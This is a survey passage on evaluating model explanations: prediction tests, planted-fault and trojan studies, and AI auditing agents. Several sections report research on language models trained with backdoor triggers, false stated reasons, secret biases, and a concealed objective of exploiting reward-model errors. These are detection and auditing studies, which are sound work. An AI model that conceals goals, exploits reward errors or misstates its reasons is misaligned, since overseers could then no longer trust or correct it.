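An explanation can improve people's predictions of a model's output without helping them understand how the model works. LIME displays the model's predicted probability next to the feature weights, so participants who are tested on the same input that LIME explained, such as an X-ray, can read off the answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) point to three earlier studies that tested people on the explained inputs. Hase and Bansal instead explained one set of inputs and tested people on another.

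They also added three other safeguards:

- Participants first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so people couldn't do well by working out the correct label.
- Participants had to answer every question. Otherwise, a method whose rules cover only a few inputs could look good because people would answer only when a rule applied.

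In the counterfactual test, participants predict the model's output for an edited input. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half left the output unchanged, which means someone who always repeated the original output would score 50%.

Written reasons can still reveal the answer, for example by saying "so this patient has pneumonia". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checks for this by having a second model predict the output from the explanation alone. It groups the explanations by whether this prediction is right, then averages the two groups' gains. If 80 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and have a gain of 30 points, while the other 20 have a gain of −10, the ordinary gain is 22 points but the adjusted gain is only 10. The adjustment stops explanations that reveal the answer from dominating the score, but doesn't treat them as bad, because a good reason may also make the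 answer obvious.

### An experiment with students

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another, like the models in the study by Kaur and colleagues, predicted from census data who had a high income. The explanations were:

- LIME;
- Anchor, which finds a rule that nearly guarantees the output;
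- a prototype method, which shows the most similar example that the model has stored;
- a decision boundary method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips;
- a combination of all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's outputs on the same new inputs again. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

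| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to be significant by chance, and the margins of error ran from 8 to 13 points. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that LIME and the prototype method help in some settings, and it doesn't rule out that the others help too. Some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples, so the forward test partly tested memory.

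The students rated LIME and the combined explanations highest, although the combined explanations did little to improve their accuracy on the census data. In general, their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help someone predict the model's output. In one case, the model called a review positive, and Anchor explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that output. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the output negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict the output for the edited review. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the hospital's mark is enough to produce a high score still can't predict the score of an X-ray without the mark.

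### Language models as predictors

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions, and their margins of error were still wide. A benchmark that compares many explanation methods on thousands of questions would need far more predictions. Researchers therefore increasingly use language models as the predictors, as they do when scoring descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Others train a model specifically to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, of the same design as the original model, to imitate the original using its explanations.

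The gain depends on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers helped both people and other language models predict further answers. Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by an average of 31.5 points and a stronger model's by 15.6, as the stronger model could already predict more without help. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because it could decline to guess. Some of its gain may therefore have come from guessing more often, which Hase and Bansal prevented by requiring a prediction every time.

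A language model may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classifier's task and the names of its categories. The classifier got half of the test inputs wrong, yet on several datasets the language models predicted more than 70% of its outputs, which required matching at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed the language models' accuracy little, and the quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. For a classifier of people's occupations, one explanation method described "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry, while another used words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The language models' average accuracy on the group of occupations that included "dentist" was 71.2% with either method.

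Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" forces the predictor to use the explanation, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. One that only identified Class 1 as "surgeon" beat every real method of this type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including a trivial explanation like this as a comparison.

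### ALMANACS

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark that uses a language model as the predictor. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The questions have no objectively right answer, so a predictor can't succeed just by knowing the subject. The test questions also contain details that never appear in the examples, which makes it harder to predict by copying the answer to the most similar example.

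For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar examples with the model's answers and, except in the baseline, their explanations. It then estimated the probability that the model would answer yes. If p is the real probability and q is the estimate, the error is:

- error = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A perfect estimate has an error of 0. With natural logarithms, estimating 60% when the real figure is 80% gives an error of about 0.09.

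Mills and colleagues tested whether four kinds of explanation helped GPT-4 predict the answers of two small language models. The explanations were similar questions with different answers, the model's own written reasons, attention weights and integrated gradients. None of them reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. Its average error without explanations was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09–0.10 for the first model and 0.08–0.10 for the second.

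To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula and wrote accurate explanations of it themselves. A rough description cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's exact weights cut it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Ten people who answered a sample of the questions also got no clear overall benefit from any of the four methods, although written reasons and attention weights helped them with the hiring questions. GPT-4 did better than the people at nearly everything, which is another reason not to assume that it needs the same explanations they do.

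Newer models' written reasons seem more useful. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ only in age and cholesterol. The predictor saw the model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other. Adding the model's explanation raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from ALMANACS, because GPT-4 had ten examples of the model's answers there and these predictors had only one, so an explanation could add more.

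Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain averaged between 30% and 36% with a model's own explanations, depending on the model's developer, and between 28% and 33% with the substitutes. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes still provided most of the benefit, so a large gain mostly shows that a sensible argument for one answer helps people guess the model's next answer.

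### Pando and the elicitation confounder

A white-box tool, which reads a model's internal numbers, can appear to succeed when the tester could have got the same information through ordinary prompting. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Suppose a tester investigates the pneumonia classifier with a sparse autoencoder and correctly predicts that the classifier will give high scores to X-rays with the mark. If the classifier could write and would have mentioned the mark when asked, the tester did not need the autoencoder to make that prediction.

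The researchers separated the two by controlling what they trained the models to say about their decisions. Each of their 720 models makes yes-or-no decisions from ten named pieces of information, or fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from details such as its brand, price and condition. The decision follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields, such as "yes if the car is used and costs less than $20,000". They trained each rule into a copy of Gemma-2, a language model with 2 billion adjustable numbers, and kept only the copies that were at least 95% accurate. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned only the decisions, and the rest learned to give false reasons, which always cited fields that the rule didn't use.

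The test then had three steps:

1. An AI agent saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions and, usually, the output of one tool for those inputs.
2. GPT-5.1 wrote down what it thought the rule was.
3. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the researchers counted how many of the model's decisions it predicted.

The model was given the start of an answer, "yes, because" or "no, because", and completed it with its reasons. The table shows average accuracy, with margins of error of about two points.

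| What the agent had besides the ten examples | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

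Asking the models for their reasons worked best when those reasons were true. When the models gave no reasons or false ones, relevance patching worked best. This modified gradient method estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, and it beat the examples alone by 4.7 and 3.7 points in those two cases, respectively. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, even though both had full access to the models' internal activity.

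The gradient methods' advantage shrinks against a stronger baseline. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generated 200,000 possible rules, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and made predictions by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% on models with no trained reasons and 78.5% on those with false ones, without using any model's internals. The program was given the form of the rules, which a real tester wouldn't know, but its score shows that the examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 used.

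Prediction accuracy probably understates how useful relevance patching is to an engineer. On the models without trained reasons, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 62% to 78%. The agent often identified the fields that mattered but not the exact cut-offs, so its predictions were still wrong. An engineer who learns that the classifier uses the mark has most of the information needed for a repair, even without knowing how bright the mark must be.

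Zhong and colleagues also looked at why some tools failed. Sparse autoencoders found features for car brands, for instance, but these were active whenever a brand appeared in the input, whether or not it affected the decision. The agent needed information about how the model used the input, and the autoencoders mostly reflected what the input contained. In one analysis, whether a field was in the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, 19% in plain gradient scores, and about 2% or less in sparse autoencoder scores.

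### A limit on what internal access can add

*Pando* also contains a proof of how much a white-box tool can improve predictions. Let D be the examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If A is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the listed information and the new input:

- 0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, measured in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It measures how much information W provides about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0.02, the tool can improve prediction by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the model would have disclosed, I is zero and the tool cannot improve prediction.

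The improvement can't be negative because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The proof of the upper limit uses the fact that the best predictor always chooses the likelier decision. If the examples and reasons make "yes" 70% likely, it will be right 70% of the time. The tool can help only by changing that probability, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much a given amount of information can change it on average.

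The limit applies only to perfect predictors. A real agent may overlook a pattern in the examples, as GPT-5.1 evidently did, and a tool that points it out could help even if it adds no new information. A developer who only wants better predictions may be satisfied with that. But the improvement could not then be credited to the tool's access to the model's internals, and a better prompt or a program like the one that voted on rules might achieve it with fewer resources.

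### Artificial rules and natural behaviour

All 720 models came from one small language model, and their rules were short and used clearly labelled fields, whereas real models may rely on patterns that nobody has named. The agent also couldn't choose its examples, but a tester could change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on such simple rules is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. That seems mostly right, but they used ready-made sparse autoencoders rather than ones trained on the altered models. They tried mixing general text into the models' training data to keep them closer to the original, but the autoencoders still did poorly.

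*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when asked to explain some code, Gemma-3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected 1,294 such prompt edits, half of which changed Gemma-3's behaviour a lot and half of which barely changed it. An AI agent then had to predict which were which.

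The agent did no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or another tool that describes a model's activity in words than with the conversation alone. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the tools changed its AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The written descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. This supports the *Pando* result with a larger model and more realistic behaviour, although the researchers didn't test gradient methods.

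### A model that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the pneumonia classifier is right about 990 of 1,000 X-rays, and its ten mistakes are all on healthy patients whose X-rays have the mark. Engineers who know the correct diagnoses but not the classifier's accuracy expect more mistakes, and correctly predict 90% of its outputs. One explanation is only the sentence "It is usually correct." Engineers who believe it predict 99% of the outputs, a gain of nine points. Another explanation identifies the mark, and engineers who use it predict every output, a gain of ten points. The two scores are almost the same, but the first explanation does not reveal the classifier's fault.

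Normalising the gain doesn't help much, since the empty explanation scores 0.9 and the one that identifies the mark scores 1. If the engineers had already assumed that the classifier was usually correct, the empty explanation would rightly have a gain of zero. But the explanation that identifies the mark would gain only one point, which random variation in a small study could easily hide.

A better solution is to test people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did. On the ten mistakes and ten correct outputs, a tester who is told "It is usually correct" gets 50% accuracy, and one who is given the explanation that identifies the mark gets 100%. Poché and colleagues also recommend including extra mistakes. But this works only if the tester has already found some mistakes that the fault causes. If every patient with the mark at the training hospitals is sick, the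 mark causes no mistakes there, and the tester again needs X-rays that show the mark without the shadow.

Mills and colleagues treat good predictions as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful and complete explanation. A full copy of the classifier's internal numbers would allow perfect predictions, but an engineer would learn nothing from reading it.

### When a tester needs predictions

A tester who can run the classifier on an X-ray doesn't need to predict its output. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that in their own test, too, anyone with access to the model could try the edited prompt. Running the model is more reliable than any explanation, and often takes less work than producing one.

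Prediction is useful when the tester can't run the model on the inputs that matter. A hospital may be unable to share its X-rays before buying the classifier, but it can say whether its technicians use a mark. Trying a risky input may be unacceptable if the model is an agent that can delete files or spend money. Doctors who use the classifier also need to know in advance which of its outputs to double-check. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) links prediction tests to the goal of knowing when a model is likely to be right.

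For these uses, the test inputs should resemble the ones the model will face, and testers should report predictions of its mistakes separately. Some explanations can also mislead even when explanations improve predictions on average. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, all five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations. For example, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma about a car by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. A tester relying on that principle would have expected the car to go straight.

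## Finding planted faults with explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations help people catch a faulty model by planting a fault in one. They give testers the faulty model and a sound one, with explanations of both, and ask whether each is fit for use. This task is closer to an engineer's job than predicting a model's outputs is, and the researchers know the right answer.

### Counting detections and false alarms

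The test needs two scores:

- detection rate = faulty models rejected / all faulty models
- false-alarm rate = sound models rejected / all sound models

Suppose 20 testers each judge a faulty and a sound version of the pneumonia classifier. With one explanation method, they reject 18 of the faulty versions and 17 of the sound ones. With another, they reject 12 faulty versions and two sound ones. The first method has the higher detection rate, 90% against 60%, but mostly because it leads testers to reject almost everything. If one in ten classifiers were faulty, only about 11% of those rejected with the first method would be faulty, barely better than picking classifiers at random. With the second method, 40% of those rejected would be faulty.

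A group without explanations is just as important, because some faults are obvious from the model's predictions.

### Four faults and 54 testers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tried 15 feature attribution methods on four kinds of fault.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
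| Mislabelled training data | Swapped the labels of 10% of the images | Maps of a mislabelled image looked much as they did when its label was right |
| Re-initialised weights | Replaced trained weights with fresh starting values, layer by layer | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods barely changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other subjects | Maps looked similar to those from a model trained on clothing |

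The classifier with the spurious correlation was 97% accurate on backgrounds that contained no animal. The researchers compared its heatmaps with an ideal map that put all its weight on the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, scored below 0.08, although they were the only methods that clearly beat random choice in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the random-model test, scored 0.58. An engineer who used either test to choose a method for this fault would have chosen badly. The researchers also made a looser comparison, between each heatmap and the same method's map of the empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78 on it, and VarGrad scored highest.

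For the mislabelled images, the similarity between maps from the two models was 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer would be unlikely to spot a wrong label by eye. For the unfamiliar inputs, gradient maps of clothing from a model trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to the maps from the right model, even though the two rankings of the pixels were almost completely unrelated. Both maps showed the outline of the clothes, which is what a person would notice.

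The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one kind of heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the models:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
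|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training data | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers also rejected the model with re-initialised weights and the one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. But for these two models and the one with mislabelled data, they based their decisions mainly on the models' wrong predictions and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

Participants used the heatmaps only for the spurious correlation. Most said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they weren't sure how to interpret this. Their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the faulty model and the sound one had the same median rating.

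Everyone in the study saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how people would have done with the predictions alone. Most people can also tell when a model has misidentified a dog, but an engineer who can't read X-rays might rely more on the heatmaps.

### Suspected and unknown faults

An engineer who suspects that a classifier uses hospital marks can collect X-rays with marks and check them, but one who doesn't suspect this has to notice the fault first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the two situations separately in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

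They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images for one category. To confirm that a model had learned the fault, they added the same artefact to images it had assigned to other categories and counted how many switched to the category with the artefact. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every category and artefact.

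The table gives the visual similarity of heatmaps for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

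The top row shows that the heatmaps found the tag when the tester had a tagged image. The second row gives the false-alarm scores, which are not much lower. On the dog pictures, gradient maps matched the tag better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

The bottom row represents a tester who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Most of these scores are low, so the two models' maps differed. But the difference can't point to a tag that isn't in the images, and an engineer rarely has a copy of the model without the fault for comparison.

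No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it. A map can highlight the background without showing that its sharpness matters. TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user defines with example images, also missed the blur. It detected the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms, but users have to supply pictures of tags, so they must already suspect that tags are a problem.

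Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some people saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images with the most influence on the output. The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were:

| What people saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
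|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV users who had received the warning rejected the faulty model. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was effective against an unknown fault. That seems right for release decisions, since a rating of 3 wouldn't stop anyone from deploying a model. However, even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both models by a point, so it may have made them stricter without making them better at telling the models apart.

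Prior suspicion helps so much because testers can find a hospital's mark with a heatmap only if they choose an X-ray that contains it, ask for an explanation of the output it affects, and recognise the highlighted area as a problem. A tester who suspects the mark does all of this deliberately, while anyone else has to choose the right X-ray and output by chance and will recognise the problem only if the mark looks out of place.

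More explanation doesn't necessarily help people find a planted fault. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everybody passes. The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw only these, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates as well. The added information was correct, but it was no help in judging whether the model was fair.

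Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. The share was lower in the other two groups, and nobody in any group worked out the whole rule. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and were more satisfied with the explanation. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the rule, so the experiment shows that irrelevant detail can do harm but provides little evidence about good explanations. It also had no sound model for comparison, so some of the people who complained about bias might have complained about any model.

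### Searching for faults automatically

A tool called SpRAy looks for unknown faults by clustering heatmaps, so that a reviewer can look at a few typical ones instead of thousands. If the pneumonia classifier used the mark, the heatmaps with a bright corner might form their own cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on planted faults and found that it struggled with complex features and with data in which very few images break the spurious pattern, which is common in medical data. In the same study, methods that use explanations to correct a model generally did better than methods that don't, but most of the explanation-based methods first need someone to label which images contain the artefact.

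*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts from the model's mistakes. It estimates how much each training example affected each test result, then groups results with similar influences, on the theory that mistakes in the same group share a cause. For a hip-fracture model moved to a new hospital, one group might contain errors caused by the old hospital's scanner, and another might contain patients of a kind missing from the training data. The method beat earlier ones on two benchmarks, but it needs mistakes to group, and the pneumonia classifier makes few at its home hospitals.

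### Heatmaps of marks that the model ignores

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report a false-alarm result. They trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In one version, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless for prediction. The third had no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods to the same test images, with and without the watermark.

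All three kinds of model produced heatmaps that highlighted the watermark, giving its area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method. Whether the model had learned to use the watermark or had seen it equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge detector produced similar pictures. When the researchers stored the same images with dark and light values swapped, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area in images without one.

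Some of that attribution may be faithful. Models trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when one appeared, so the watermark affected them. A model trained on images with useless watermarks may also have to process them to recognize the animal underneath. But an engineer looking for a fault needs to know whether the watermark pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and these heatmaps barely showed that.

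The result also casts doubt on some apparent successes. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), heatmaps pooled over many images began to highlight a planted watermark once it was on about 15% of the training images, before the model relied on it heavily. The heatmaps may have given an early warning, or they may have responded to the watermark as they would to any conspicuous mark, the effect Clark and colleagues found.

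Tracing a fault back to the training data can separate harmful examples from harmless ones. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a trigger that changed a language model's answers only on certain prompts. The training data also included harmless examples with the same trigger. One method ranked training examples by their effect on the answer. About 95% of the examples in its top 5% were harmful, and it hardly ever picked the harmless ones with the trigger. A second method, which looked for examples with similar internal activity, picked 21% of those harmless examples, twice the rate of random selection. Deleting the top 10% of the first method's list cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

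### Trojans in image models

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a model give a particular wrong output whenever some trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put 12 trojans into an ImageNet classifier. One made the model label almost any picture a bullfrog if it had a smiley-face patch on it. Another could make the model label an ordinary photograph a cicada if it contained a fork. The patches, and triggers that changed the style of the whole image, worked 82% to 100% of the time, while natural objects such as the fork worked 31% to 43% of the time.

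The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a trigger patch. Most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did. Testers might not have such an image in practice, so the researchers also tried nine feature synthesis tools, which build images that push the model towards a chosen output. If a fork is the planted trigger for "cicada", a tool that works should produce something like a fork in its images for "cicada".

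In a survey, 1,000 people looked at the synthesised images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better than that, but none led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and all of them failed on the style triggers. People did best when they saw the output of all nine tools together, though the advantage was not statistically significant.

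Even these scores overstate how well the tools would work for a real tester. The researchers pointed the tools at the output they had tampered with and gave participants a list of options, while a real tester would have to search 1,000 outputs without a list. The survey also didn't include a model without a trojan, so it didn't measure how often the same pictures would have convinced people that a sound model had one.

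### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

The best-known positive result comes from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). Olson and colleagues trained two AI agents to play the video game *Space Invaders*, one of which couldn't see the part of the screen with the player's ship. The agents had nearly equal average scores, and people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

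Thirty people watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied 20 counterfactual examples, each showing a moment in the game and a slightly altered version in which the agent would make a different move. In the flawed agent's examples, the alterations never moved the ship, because its position didn't affect the agent's moves. The share who picked the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody correctly named the flaw after the video, but 60% did after the examples.

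A second group of 30 saw real frames from other moments in the game instead of the altered ones. These often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. The share who picked the right agent fell from 63% to 47%, though this could be due to chance. Since this group also had a second try and didn't improve, practice alone probably doesn't explain the first group's gain.

However, the researchers told all participants that one of the two agents had a faulty sensor and listed four things it might not detect. The software also tallied each participant's answers about what each agent attended to, and several participants found the tally helpful. The study is good evidence that the right explanation can help people locate a fault once they know it exists.

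Later work supports part of this. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) recreated the flawed agent. In its examples, two methods left the ship in place for the flawed agent but sometimes moved it for the normal one. But in *ACTER* (2024), counterfactual explanations of car crashes did not help non-experts diagnose and correct a driving agent's failures. That task required people to follow a chain of events, which is harder than noticing that one object never moves.

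### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Most planted faults are stronger and simpler than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that a planted trojan tends to link trigger and output very strongly, which may make it much easier to find than the faults in real debugging. The 85% threshold in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also selects for strong faults. A real classifier may rely only partly on a hospital's mark and also use genuine signs of disease.

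Some newer datasets take their faults from real data. For *SpurBreast* (2025), Won, De Neve and colleagues examined more than 100 features of patients, scanners and procedures in a collection of breast MRI scans. They built their tests around the two strongest spurious signals, the scanner's magnetic field strength and the orientation of the image. Field strength affects the whole scan, so a heatmap has no specific region to highlight.

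Software testing researchers have been planting faults for longer, and they study a different kind. They use tools to look for mistakes in how developers set up or train a network, such as a badly chosen learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four such tools on a mix of real and planted faults. When only the known repair counted as correct, no tool had an average recall above 0.31 or an average precision above 0.23.

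They then searched for other repairs that worked at least as well, training each candidate ten times to allow for random variation. With these included, the best tool had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.41. Tests of heatmaps could have the same problem, because a fault with one known cause may have several good repairs. An explanation that leads an engineer to any of these repairs is useful, even if it doesn't match the answer key.

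Real faults are hard to collect. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked 305 supposedly real faults from five benchmarks against the original bug reports. Only 47 matched the report's faulty code, fix and training data and also used realistic data. After relaxing the rules on data for one type of fault, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. A benchmark described as containing real faults may therefore be partly artificial.

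As with artificial networks and rules, a tool's failure to find a planted fault should count for more than its success. But Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, since the benchmark covers only 12 trojans and one type of question.

### Explanations compared with behavioural tests

Several of these studies established which models were faulty with an ordinary behavioural test, which uses only inputs and outputs. Adding a hospital tag and counting how many outputs change doesn't require an explanation, and an engineer who already suspects the pneumonia classifier could run the same test with the hospital's mark.

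On the cat and dog images, the heatmaps hardly separated the models that used the watermark from those trained with watermarks that didn't help predict the label. Changing the test data so that the watermark no longer predicted the label did separate them. The AUC of the models that used the watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while that of the other models stayed at 0.89.

The behavioural test is usually the better choice for a suspected fault. It takes little work and gives a clear answer if the tester can add or remove the feature realistically, which is easy for a tag but hard for an MRI scanner's field strength once the scan has been taken.

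Unknown faults are a problem for behavioural tests too, because nobody tests for a mark they haven't thought of. Explanations could help by suggesting what to test. A false lead takes an engineer little time to check, so even a method with many false alarms could be worth using if it sometimes leads to a real fault. To measure this, researchers would have to count the faults that engineers using explanations confirm in a fixed time, and compare that with the number confirmed by engineers who spend the same time looking through the model's mistakes. None of the studies with human testers described here did this.

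Software can also generate suspicions about a model's faults. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, and tests it on models with secret instructions to favour certain loan applicants. Whenever the search found one of these planted biases, it also correctly identified which applicants the model favoured.

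## AI agents that audit and repair models with explanations

In the planted-fault studies, people looked at an explanation and gave a verdict, whereas in a newer kind of test an AI agent carries out the whole investigation. The agent is a language model that can query the model under study, run tools on it and choose what to try next. It investigates the same models with and without an explanation tool, and the tool's score is the difference in the agent's success rate.

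### From human teams to agents

This kind of test grew out of an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, a second network that scores a language model's answers during training. For example, the language model recommended bottled water too often. Four teams of researchers then tried to find this secret objective.

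Three of the four teams found the objective, so an audit can uncover something that a model conceals. But four teams are too few to show which tools helped them succeed, and the researchers cannot repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, replaced the teams with an agent that researchers could rerun from scratch as often as they liked. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to solving the game. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the bottled-water hypothesis, then confirmed it by testing the model.

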